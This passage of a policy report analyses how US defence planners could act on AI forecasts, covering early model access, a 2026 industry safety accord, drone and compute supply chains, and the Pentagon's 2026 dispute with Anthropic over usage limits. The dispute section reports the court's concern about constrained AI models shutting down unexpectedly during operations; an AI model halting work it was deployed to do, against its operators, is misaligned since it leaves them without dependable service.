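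The restrictions may also make future notice less reliable. Developers now know that officials may delay a product after seeing a dangerous capability, so they have a reason to disclose less or disclose later. OpenAI cooperated anyway, and a developer that hid a capability would risk harsher treatment if someone else found it. Still, planners who want candid information about the next two years would probably get more of it through an office that has no power over releases.

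### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Executive Order, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and a dedicated internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor will assess the safeguards, and an independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

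Monitoring during training could reveal a capability earlier than the June order does, because without it officials may wait until a model is nearly ready for partners. But as Edwards describes them, none of the four layers requires a company to tell the government what it finds. The monitoring focuses on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, so it is not designed to give notice of most military equipment. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

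*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. The accord may help most with advance notice by letting outside auditors learn about unreleased models. The auditors can warn the government only if their agreements with the developers allow it.

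Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. An order signed alongside the accord tells federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", so the task force's name does not limit it to superhuman systems. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

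The task force could connect intelligence about rivals with technical knowledge inside the Pentagon, since it includes a senior official from each side, but none of its four members runs weapons buying. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out that Trump announced the task force without saying what powers it would have. It therefore added a possible way to pass on warnings but no new source of them.

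### What 30 days can achieve

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on 24 February, and partners received it on 7 April. Had the June order existed in February, the government could have had access on 8 March, 30 days before the partners and 12 days after the staff.

That would have let officials search military software for flaws and begin repairs while very few people had the model. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that may need help, but not defence suppliers, whose networks are just as likely to run the affected software. Thirty days is unlikely to be enough to finish the work, because each supplier still has to test and install the patches.

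Restricting access is faster. OpenAI's limited preview lasted 12 days before the reported approval, so a month was ample time for the government to decide who should have the model first. Building anything is another matter:

| Step | Time | Share covered by 30 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 before approval of a broad release | 12 days | All |
| JASSM cruise missile, from appropriation to signed contract | 6 months | 16 per cent |
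| Illustrative plant, from decision to first useful output | 48 months | 2 per cent |
| Modest modification of a nuclear warhead | About 10 years | Under 1 per cent |
| Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine | About 11 years | Under 1 per cent |

Even the rejected 90-day period would have covered only about 6 per cent of the plant's lead time.

Under the warning formula, the illustrative 48-month plant is 30 months late even if the planner starts on the day of the demonstration. If the demonstration was the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, a planner who waited for the public announcement would be about 31 months late, and one with government access about 30, so the order would have removed roughly 3 per cent of the delay.

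Planners can still use early tests of a model to correct a forecast. If testers found in March that a capability expected in 2028 already existed, planners could bring forward decisions about the next capability. But testers would have to share at least a summary with planners, which the published order does not require.

### Notice about rivals

The June order gives the government access to models from developers that choose to cooperate. A rival's developers won't volunteer their models to the NSA, so planners have to rely on intelligence and on what the rival makes public.

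Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish open-weight models, which American testers can examine without permission. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that open models were "not far behind" the industry's own, and the best Chinese open models are now some months behind the strongest publicly released American models.

That gap gives planners a rough warning. When an American developer demonstrates a capability, planners can assume that a Chinese open-weight model may match it within months. Suppose matching it takes six months and putting it to military use takes another twelve. Planners would then have 18 months between the American demonstration and the military need, as in the plant example, and the plant would still be 30 months late. The same warning would be enough for buying drones that take a year to deliver.

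Planners should be careful with this method, because the release of an open-weight model shows only the latest date by which a Chinese developer gained a capability. The developer may have had it earlier, or may be keeping a stronger version for itself. Generous and colleagues describe the links between Chinese AI companies and the armed forces as tight, so a company could give the military a model that it never releases. Comparing a Chinese open-weight model with an unreleased American one can also make China look further behind than it is.

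The gap does not help when the rival makes the discovery first. American agencies might then notice unusual purchases of chips, new construction or the disappearance of particular researchers from public conferences. Each of these has innocent explanations, so an agency that reports every one will produce many false alarms. Physical preparations are easier to spot. An analyst who reports a rival's first large orders for boat engines may give an American factory years of notice without knowing anything about the AI model that will steer the boats.

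### The committee Congress asked for

Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, calls for the Pentagon to look more than 30 days ahead, both at AI in general and at rivals. It required the Pentagon to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

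The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are the co-chairs. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the chief AI officer. The secretary of defence can add representatives from the military departments, innovation centres and other parts of the Pentagon.

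The committee has six duties:

- Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists today, and for reducing its risks.
- Analyse the forecast trajectory of AI "across multiple time horizons", including models, agents, new chip designs and the infrastructure needed to deploy AI at the scale expected in future.
- Assess where adversaries' technology, operations and doctrine may be heading, also over various time horizons.
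- Study how advanced AI would affect the Pentagon's own networks, training, doctrine and resources.
- Prepare a strategy for adoption and oversight, with broad estimates of the money, staff and infrastructure required and measurable goals to guide budgets.
- Analyse threats from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop ways to counter them.

Much of this is to prepare the Pentagon for artificial general intelligence, which the act does not define. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that an earlier version described it as AI with the potential to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. A forecast of that one milestone would be a poor guide to industrial planning, because different military uses of AI will arrive on different dates. The act's wording on time horizons lets the committee give separate dates for narrower capabilities.

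None of the six duties mentions the defence industrial base. The infrastructure clauses cover what is needed to run AI, which most naturally means data centres, power and networks rather than missile plants. The omission is odd because the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who is responsible for the Pentagon's industrial policy, sits on the committee. That official could ask which factories each forecast would affect, and the duty to develop countermeasures is a reason to ask.

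Congress addressed factories elsewhere in the act. Kraus reports that one section requires the Army to expand robotic automation at munitions plants, while another restricts purchases of batteries with Chinese components or technology in phases starting in 2028, 2029 and 2031. Battery makers therefore have at least two years' notice of the first restriction, and its date is set in law, which makes it firmer than any date an AI forecast can offer.

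The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The President's budget request for fiscal 2028 is legally due the next day. Unless budget officials see the committee's work in draft, the first request it can influence from the start will be the one for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028. The committee expires on 31 December 2027, before that request goes to Congress.

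It is unclear whether the committee has ever met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material by 30 June 2026 indicating that the Pentagon had established it on time or held a first meeting. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either event, so the lack of public material is weak evidence that neither had happened. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it may meet only three or four times before the report is due.

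Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could make the Pentagon prepare for advanced AI when other business would otherwise take priority. They also see a serious risk that its busy members will send subordinates who write an acceptable report but avoid the difficult disagreements. The act gives the committee no dedicated staff or budget. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the defence secretary for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues believe steady attention from even one or a few members of Congress would improve the committee's chances.

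The Pentagon is also slow to evaluate the AI it already uses. Another section of the act gives it until June 2027 to complete a standard framework for assessing models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Even a fast and accurate warning about a new model would reach the department while it was still working out how to assess the models it has.

Staffing is also a worry. In 2022 the Pentagon made one office responsible for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI. The GAO found that this office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in October in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The shortage matters more because a June memorandum told national security agencies to adopt AI faster (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

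The finding is good evidence that the Pentagon can authorise AI posts and then leave them empty, which is a bad sign for a committee with no posts of its own. It is much weaker evidence about whether the Pentagon can use advance notice, because that office does not run the NSA's tests, watch rivals or order equipment. The staffing figure also predates the June order by about four months, so it cannot show how well officials have used the early access developers have given them since.

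## From a forecast to factories, stockpiles and computing power

Suppose an official receives a believable warning that an AI capability will arrive in 2029. The manager of a motor factory cannot do much with it. The manager needs to know how many motors the government wants, of what kind, by which month, and who will pay for the machines that make them. Getting from the date to the order takes seven steps:

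1. *Forecast.* Planners state the capability, the stage of arrival and a range of dates.
2. *Military scenario.* They describe a war in which the capability matters, including its length and the enemy's forces.
3. *Quantity.* They work out how many finished items that war would use up.
4. *Parts and materials.* They multiply the quantity by the parts in one item, then by the materials in each part.
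5. *Present output.* They compare the result with what suppliers already make, leaving out suppliers the law forbids and output that other customers have reserved.
6. *Slowest step.* They find the part that would arrive last, because nobody can finish the item without it.
7. *Purchase.* They choose the contract, loan or stockpile that would make that part arrive sooner.

An AI forecast supplies only the first step, and planners can make large errors in the next two. If they multiply four estimates to get a quantity, and each true value is 1.5 times the estimate, they will order about a fifth of what they need. A careless guess about the length of the war may do more harm to a factory plan than a two-year error in the AI arrival date.

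### How far CNA's framework goes

CNA, a non-profit research organisation that works mainly for the US Navy, has published one of the more systematic methods of looking for weak points in the defence industrial base. In *Event-Derived Defense Industrial Base Framework*, Reichard-Flynn and Preston (2025) reviewed more than a decade of GAO's annual weapon assessments and recorded what disrupted each programme, why, and with what result. They sorted these events into four categories (development, programme management, production and workforce) and drew up indicators for each. The supply-chain indicators are the availability of parts and materials, stable material costs, early identification of hard-to-obtain components, and surge capacity. An analyst marks each indicator as met, partially met or not met.

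The framework helps most with finding the slowest step. For example, a single forge makes and refurbishes shafts for the Navy's surface ships and submarines, and its delays hold up every vessel that needs one. A planner who counted only shipyards would miss this bottleneck. The Navy noticed early that other buyers also wanted the high-capacity chillers used in its new frigate, and it set up a second production line.

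The framework does not turn a forecast into quantities or dates. It is based on past events, so it does not account for equipment that depends on a future AI capability. Reichard-Flynn and Preston caution that the number of indicators a programme meets does not show how much each one mattered. Nobody has tested whether the indicators predict trouble. The two case studies, a naval radar and the Columbia-class submarine, come from the same GAO assessments that supplied the indicators, so it is unsurprising that they fit the framework well.

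Their main recommendation is still relevant to anyone who expects AI to arrive early. They want the Pentagon to improve its own design, testing and management before it tries to change the supply chain, because it controls these directly and early mistakes compound. The Navy set an aggressive schedule for the Columbia-class submarines and started building parts of them before the design and some of the technology were ready. If a forecast frightens officials into doing the same with an autonomous weapon, the weapon could arrive later.

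### An order for drones that find their own targets

Small attack drones that can find a target without a radio link make a good test of the seven steps, because much of their hardware already exists. Suppose forecasters give even odds that such a drone will qualify under jamming by the middle of 2029. The scenario is a 60-day defence of a coastline, in which the defenders attack 500 boats, vehicles and guns a day and need two hits on each. That makes 30,000 targets, and

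drones used = targets × hits per target ÷ share of drones that arrive.

Using the midpoints of CSIS estimates from Ukraine, 75 per cent of drones reach their targets with AI-assisted navigation and 15 per cent do without it. The defenders would therefore use 80,000 self-guiding drones or 400,000 piloted ones. Adding a quarter for training and spares brings the totals to 100,000 and 500,000. The scenario is invented, and the Ukrainian figures are for simpler guidance than the self-guiding drones would have.

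The total requirement for each part is the number of drones multiplied by the amount used per drone. Only the magnet figure has a published source. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* puts 5 to 15 grams of magnet in each small motor. The other amounts per drone are illustrative.

| Item | Amount per drone | 100,000 self-guiding drones | 500,000 piloted drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | 4 | 400,000 | 2 million |
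| Rare-earth magnets | 20–60 g | 2–6 tonnes | 10–30 tonnes |
| Batteries | 0.15 kWh | 15 MWh | 75 MWh |
| Processors for target recognition | 1, or none if piloted | 100,000 | None |
| Explosive | 1 kg | 100 tonnes | 500 tonnes |

Some of these amounts are small. Fifteen megawatt-hours is the battery capacity of about 250 electric cars, if each holds 60 kilowatt-hours. The difficulty is getting the parts from permitted sources. American law keeps Chinese components out of the military's drones, and CSIS reports that China makes about 90 per cent of the world's sintered magnets, processes about two-thirds of its lithium and produces more than 70 per cent of its graphite for battery anodes. The Pentagon's drone programme adds sourcing rules for thirteen kinds of component, including motors, batteries and payloads, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain*.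 Planners who compared their needs with total world output would miss this problem, because that total includes Chinese parts the military cannot use.

Good figures exist for the output of finished drones. The Pentagon buys piloted attack drones through the Gauntlets, competitions within its Drone Dominance programme. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the plan to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 drones over two years. From the first round to the last, orders rise from 30,000 drones to 150,000, and the price per drone falls from $5,000 to the $2,300 target.

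The first round has gone more slowly than that. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) reports that eleven companies received orders for 22,320 drones, due within four and a half months. By 25 August, more than five months after the competition ended, they had delivered 13,440. Only three companies had finished delivering, and the Pentagon had not yet accepted any drones from one of them.

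That is at most about 2,700 drones a month. At this rate, 100,000 would take just over three years, and finishing them in one year would require about three times the output. The rate should rise, since the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second round (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). By comparison, the American programme's manager expects Ukraine to make 6 million small attack drones in 2026 (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Scaling What Works*), or about 100,000 every six days. But Ukrainian factories can use cheap Chinese parts.

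The slowest step is probably the supply of permitted components rather than assembly. Inside Unmanned Systems lists sensors, motors, batteries, chips, speed controllers and navigation systems among the shortages. Reichard-Flynn and Preston wrote that, after a war starts, industry can increase production of simple items such as drones more effectively than that of complex ones. Judging by the first Gauntlet, this seems true of airframes but not of the components inside them.

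Planners also have to find the slowest step further up the supply chain. A new motor factory without permitted magnets would only shift the delay from motors to magnets. Schadlow writes in *Commercial Innovation, Not Government Production, Will Win Drone War* that China has already restricted exports of motors, batteries and flight controllers to the United States, Europe and Ukraine.

The Pentagon has begun funding components. In August it gave PDW, an Alabama drone company, conditional backing of $820 million to expand component production (TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts*). That is nearly as much as the budget for the 340,000 drones. PDW was not selected as a supplier in the first Gauntlet, but assessors liked its production capacity, and a component maker can sell to whichever drone companies win.

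The Army also wants to make components itself through a project called SkyFoundry, which could fill a gap that private firms have been slow to close. Schadlow objects that if the Army makes drones, it will take scarce parts away from American companies. That objection is strong only if the Army assembles drones from the same motors and batteries as everyone else, rather than adding a new source of them.

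### Which parts are worth buying whatever the AI date

In this scenario, the defenders need at least 400,000 motors whether or not the AI arrives. If it is late, they need five times as many, because more of their drones will miss. The same is true of magnets, batteries and explosives. Capacity to make the smaller quantity is therefore worth paying for whenever the AI arrives, provided the military expects to fight with small drones. Commercial drone makers could also use the motors and batteries. DroneLife (2026) reports that a presidential proclamation in August called for more domestic capacity to meet both "military and commercial requirements".

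The lower figure for self-guiding drones assumes that the number of targets stays the same. If commanders attacked five times as many targets because the drones were better, the force would again need 500,000 drones. That would strengthen the case for motors and magnets.

Magnets are an especially cheap precaution. At an assumed $200 a kilogram, six tonnes would cost $1.2 million, while 100,000 drones at the Pentagon's target price would cost $230 million. CSIS recommends modest reserves of magnets, carbon-fibre materials and battery ingredients, just large enough to buy time. The magnets would have to fit the motors that factories make. Finished batteries are less suitable for long-term storage because they deteriorate.

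When to buy the processor for target recognition depends on when the AI arrives. At the Ukrainian price of $300 each, 100,000 guidance modules would cost $30 million, which is affordable, but modules bought in 2027 may be too weak for the software that qualifies in 2029. It makes more sense to design the airframe with space, a standard connector and enough battery power for the module, and to order the modules later. Trials under jamming also depend on the AI, although the test range is useful for piloted drones.

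Infrared detectors are harder to plan for. A piloted drone can do without one in daylight, but a drone that has to recognise targets by itself at night probably can't. CSIS finds that a handful of Western plants make the specialised semiconductors for these sensors and need years to expand. If planners wait for the AI to qualify before ordering detectors, they could be left with 100,000 airframes and too few detectors. If they order early and the AI is late, other weapons could use some of the detectors, but those weapons may need fewer or a different type.

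### What a firm needs before it invests

A company that reads a forecast of self-guiding drones has to estimate the chances that the AI will arrive, that Congress will then pay for the drones, and that the Pentagon will buy from this company rather than a competitor. Suppose a motor line costs $20 million and brings in $25 million after running costs if the orders come, and nothing if they don't. The forecast gives a 60 per cent chance that the AI arrives in time, and the company puts its chance of then getting the orders at 50 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 30 per cent chance of both, so the expected income is $7.5 million, much less than the line costs.

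The government could offer to pay a sum *G* if the orders never come. Ignoring interest and any dislike of risk, the company breaks even when

0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × *G* = 20,

so *G* is about $17.9 million. Now suppose that better forecasting raises the chance of timely arrival from 60 to 80 per cent. The guarantee falls only to $16.7 million. If the government instead keeps the old forecast but promises to buy from this company once the AI arrives, the guarantee falls to $12.5 million. With these figures, the promise reduces the company's risk much more than the better forecast does. This is why a forecast without an order is such a weak demand signal.

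Industry complaints also support this. Reichard-Flynn and Preston cite a survey by the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body, in which firms mentioned unpredictable or inconsistent government demand more often than any other supply-chain problem. Firms have an interest in saying so, because they benefit from steadier orders. But the Pentagon has run on stopgap funding in 14 of the 15 years Reichard-Flynn and Preston counted, so the complaint has some basis.

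Larger orders also reduce the unit price. When the Navy raised its order for the radar in CNA's case study from 26 to 64, the expected cost of each one fell by nearly half. Multi-year munitions contracts save less, with estimates ranging from under 5 per cent to 15 per cent, and they make it harder for the Pentagon to change its plans. That is a minor drawback when buying motors but a serious one when buying AI processors.

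The Gauntlets give drone companies real orders, but for short periods. The plan reduces the number of suppliers from twelve to five, so a typical company starts with a less than even chance of still having orders at the end. This kind of competition is good at finding cheap designs, but it gives a company little reason to build a large factory.

AI developers want different contract terms than motor makers do. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. They preferred negotiable contracts that the Pentagon awarded quickly and that left room to revise the product. A motor maker needs orders for a fixed quantity over several years. A single contract for the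 whole drone would probably suit neither, which is an argument for buying the airframe and the software separately.

A government could also promise to order a stated quantity once an AI capability passes a stated test. Companies would then know how large an order to expect if the forecast came true. The Pentagon's AI roadmap instead ties its actions to the calendar. Gaskins sorts them by whether they take less than a year, one to three years, or longer, and they include early investment in domestic AI chips and their supply chain.

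European commitments give suppliers no firmer signal about AI than American ones do. Neither the European Union's 2030 goal for joint purchasing nor NATO's 2024 pledge on industrial planning depends on what AI can do. Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review came closer, promising a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would use AI to connect sensors and weapons. But 2027 is a delivery target for a government project, and no purchase depends on an outside developer reaching a given level of AI.

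### Computing power

Planners worry that there are too few motors. Computing power is plentiful, but other people are using it. The seven steps still apply to computing power if "present output" means capacity that the government could obtain.

Suppose the force in the drone example needs 20,000 advanced processors in data centres during the war, to retrain its recognition software as the enemy changes decoys and to help staff choose targets. At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 30 megawatts. Cloud companies have far more capacity than that, but the Pentagon may lack the right to use it at short notice and buildings secure enough for classified work.

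A reservation contract could provide that right. For example, renting 20,000 processors all year at $3 an hour each would cost about $526 million. If a cloud provider charged a tenth of that to guarantee the same capacity within a few days of a request, the government would pay about $53 million in a year without an emergency. Using the processors for two months in an emergency would add about $88 million. The United States has a similar arrangement for aircraft, the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise planes for emergencies in return for access to peacetime government business.

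The provider would have to interrupt civilian customers when the government called, so the contract should specify whose work stops. Without such terms, the Pentagon could try to use the priority powers in the Defense Production Act, but it would be arguing over details when it needed the processors. A reservation is also of little use for classified work unless the provider has already prepared secure rooms, staff and networks. This preparation is likely to be the slowest step, and the government can pay for it without knowing when any particular AI capability will arrive.

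The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for adequate access to advanced computing across the national security agencies. The roadmap should include highly secure AI data centres and a test range for military AI, if Congress provides the money. The memorandum does not state how much computing would be adequate. Planners would need a scenario and a quantity, as they do for drones.

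A lack of electricity can delay a data centre even when the chips are available. A new site needs a grid connection and transformers, and a site that matters in wartime also needs protection and a second source of power. Iranian drone strikes in 2026 knocked out power to Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Ten 3-megawatt sites would be harder to disable than one 30-megawatt site, but they would cost more to guard and connect.

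Civilian demand also limits the supply of components. AI data centres have made memory chips scarce, and the drone's recognition processor needs them too. Reichard-Flynn and Preston describe the Pentagon as a low-volume microelectronics customer with unusual demands and little commercial leverage. While memory is scarce, a drone company that wants 100,000 chips can expect to wait. American priority orders could help with factories in the United States but have little force over those in South Korea, which make much of the world's memory.

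A planner can avoid some of this competition by choosing memory and processors that civilian products already use in large numbers, and by buying a year's supply early. But this makes it harder to switch if the software later needs better parts. For data centres, the cloud companies are the largest buyers, so the Pentagon will usually get chips sooner through them than by ordering on its own.

### Depending on a few model suppliers

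Armed forces that have the chips and data centres still need a supplier for the AI models. A self-guiding drone could run its recognition software on board, so the developer could not switch the software off in flight. But the armed forces would depend on the developer for updates, and on a handful of companies for the frontier models that run in data centres. A dispute in 2026 showed that they can lose one of these companies as a supplier quickly.

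Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited the use of Anthropic's Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. Drawing on the court's opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms, and the company refused. On 3 March he declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

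Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

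The Pentagon argues that it needs reliable AI in war and that a company should not decide during an operation which lawful uses of its product to allow. The appeals court's majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Planners try to avoid Chinese magnets for much the same reason, since an outsider could cut off the supply when it was most needed.

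Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It has also warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The point about reliability deserves some weight in the drone example, because a developer that believes its model will confuse a fishing boat with a landing craft is giving the buyer useful information, whether or not it should have the right to refuse. If companies can be punished for refusing, some may decide not to sell to the Pentagon at all.

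Both sides have a reasonable case about what a supplier should be able to restrict. The Pentagon's choice of a supply-chain label as the remedy is harder to defend. It could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor, which would have solved the reliability problem without the wider damage to the company. The label's one practical advantage for the Pentagon was that it also covered contractors that used Claude in their work for the department.

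Losing a supplier can also mean losing access to its newest models. Hegseth issued his ultimatum on the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. A planner with an accurate forecast of that model's ability to find software flaws could still have wrongly assumed that the Pentagon would be among its users.

NSPM-11 is meant to prevent a similar dispute. It requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it. The memorandum also gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they can quickly bring in models from several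 vendors.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) defends these rules as a remedy for dependence on a single vendor, which it blames on the previous administration. A commander needs to know that a system will work tomorrow, and having several vendors is sensible under almost any policy. Critics are more worried about how the government will use the AI. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum's support for civil liberties is only nominal.

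The memorandum's industrial aims also conflict, because a ban on withdrawal makes each supplier more dependable but may reduce the number willing to sign. Approval rules could delay an urgent repair if officials are slow to decide whether a change is material. No clause can force a developer to keep improving a model for a customer it no longer wants. For the drone, the Pentagon could reduce this risk by buying a permanent copy of the recognition model, with the data and tools to retrain it.

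An agency that uses data-centre models would have to qualify a second supplier before it needed one. The order to remove Claude set a 180-day deadline, which is short compared with the lead time for a missile but three times as long as the war in the drone scenario. Nobody has published how long it takes to replace a model when users must test the new one, reconnect it to classified data and retrain staff. The agency could find out by switching one important task to a second model for a week each year.

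## Deciding what to build when the date is uncertain

A planner can turn an uncertain forecast into an order in two ways. One is to take the most likely date, say 2029, and fix the quantities and contracts for that year. If the AI arrives in 2027 or 2034, much of the work will be wrong. The other is to prepare for a range of dates, starting with work that is worth doing for most of them, and to adjust at signposts. Signposts are observable events, agreed beforehand, at which planners review the plan or begin its next stage.

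Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, call these approaches "predict-then-act" and "monitor-and-adapt". They cite British pandemic planning as a failure of the first. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which would exclude most of the AI threats that could justify a new factory.

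Predicting a date still helps suppliers by giving them one quantity and one deadline, and it works well when the forecast covers only the next year or so.

### Waiting, building now or building in stages

Suppose a factory for a countermeasure costs $2 billion. If a rival gains the AI capability within the planning period and the United States is unprepared, the damage will be $10 billion. Forecasters put the probability of arrival at 0.3. Nobody knows exactly how the AI will behave, so a countermeasure designed today has a 0.5 chance of being obsolete and useless when it is needed. All these figures are invented. In billions of dollars, the expected costs are

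waiting = 0.3 × 10 = 3.0

building now = 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5.

Building now is the more expensive choice because the government pays for the factory whatever happens, but there is only a 15 per cent chance that the AI arrives and the early design still works, and the factory helps only if both are true.

A third option is to spend 0.3 now on a site, permits and trials, and the other 2 only when a signpost shows that the AI is coming. The design will then be up to date, but the factory will start late and leave a loss of 4:

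building in stages = 0.3 + 0.3 × (2 + 4) = 2.1.

If there were no risk of obsolescence, building now would cost 2.0, which is 0.1 less than staging. Staging saves an average of 1.4 by putting off the main payment, because seven times out of ten the government never has to make it. But it also adds 0.3 for the early work and an average of 1.2 for the damage a late factory fails to prevent, a total of 1.5. The gap is so small that a 4 per cent chance of obsolescence is enough to make staging cheaper.

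The next table varies the probability of arrival.

| Probability of arrival | Wait | Build now, 0.5 chance of obsolescence | Build now, no obsolescence | Build in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 5.7 |

When the early design may well be obsolete, staging is cheapest at any probability above 7.5 per cent, so forecasters who put the chance at 10 per cent and at 90 per cent can still agree on what to do. When the design cannot go out of date, building now is cheapest above about 28 per cent. With these costs, an engineer's opinion of how long the design will last would help the planner more than a better forecast.

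The comparison somewhat overstates the cost of building now, because a government whose first factory was obsolete could still build a second at the signpost. That would cut the cost from $3.5 billion to $2.9 billion, still well above the $2.1 billion for staging. The $10 billion figure is the hardest to defend, since nobody can price a lost battle with confidence. If both the $10 billion and the $4 billion were doubled, staging would still cost least, at $3.3 billion, compared with $5.0 billion for building now and $6.0 billion for waiting.

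The staged option depends on a timely signpost. If the signpost comes too late for the factory to help at all, the government has spent 0.3 and still suffers the full loss of 10. A plan whose signpost is always that late has an expected cost of 3.3, which is more than doing nothing, or 3.9 if officials order the factory anyway. If the signpost is only somewhat late, staging still beats waiting as long as the late factory keeps the loss below 7.

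False alarms cost less. If the signpost also appeared in half the cases where the AI never arrived, the government would waste 2 each time, and the expected cost would rise from 2.1 to 2.8. A planner should usually prefer an early signpost that is sometimes wrong to a reliable one that may come too late.

### Robust decision making

Calculating expected costs requires a probability, and experts may not agree on one. In the RAND report *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed robust decision making for deep uncertainty, which they define as a situation where analysts do not know, or decision makers cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. They look for a strategy that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, rather than the best strategy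 for one of them.

The analysts first list the available actions, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the measures of success, and the possible relationships among them. A computer combines these into hundreds to millions of scenarios, each of which pairs one strategy with one future. People use the results to propose a strategy that seems robust, and the computer searches for futures in which it fails. They revise the strategy, add surprises that were not in the model, and search again. At the end they know which futures the strategy does not cover and can decide whether to accept that risk.

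The usual measure of failure is regret, the difference between a strategy's result and the best result that any available strategy could have achieved in the same future. When the results are costs,

regret = cost of the chosen strategy − lowest cost available in that future.

This table applies the measure to the factory, in billions of dollars.

| Strategy | AI does not arrive | AI arrives, early design works | AI arrives, early design obsolete | Largest regret |
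|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 8 | 3.7 | 8 |
| Build now | 2 | 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Build in stages | 0.3 | 4.3 | 0 | 4.3 |

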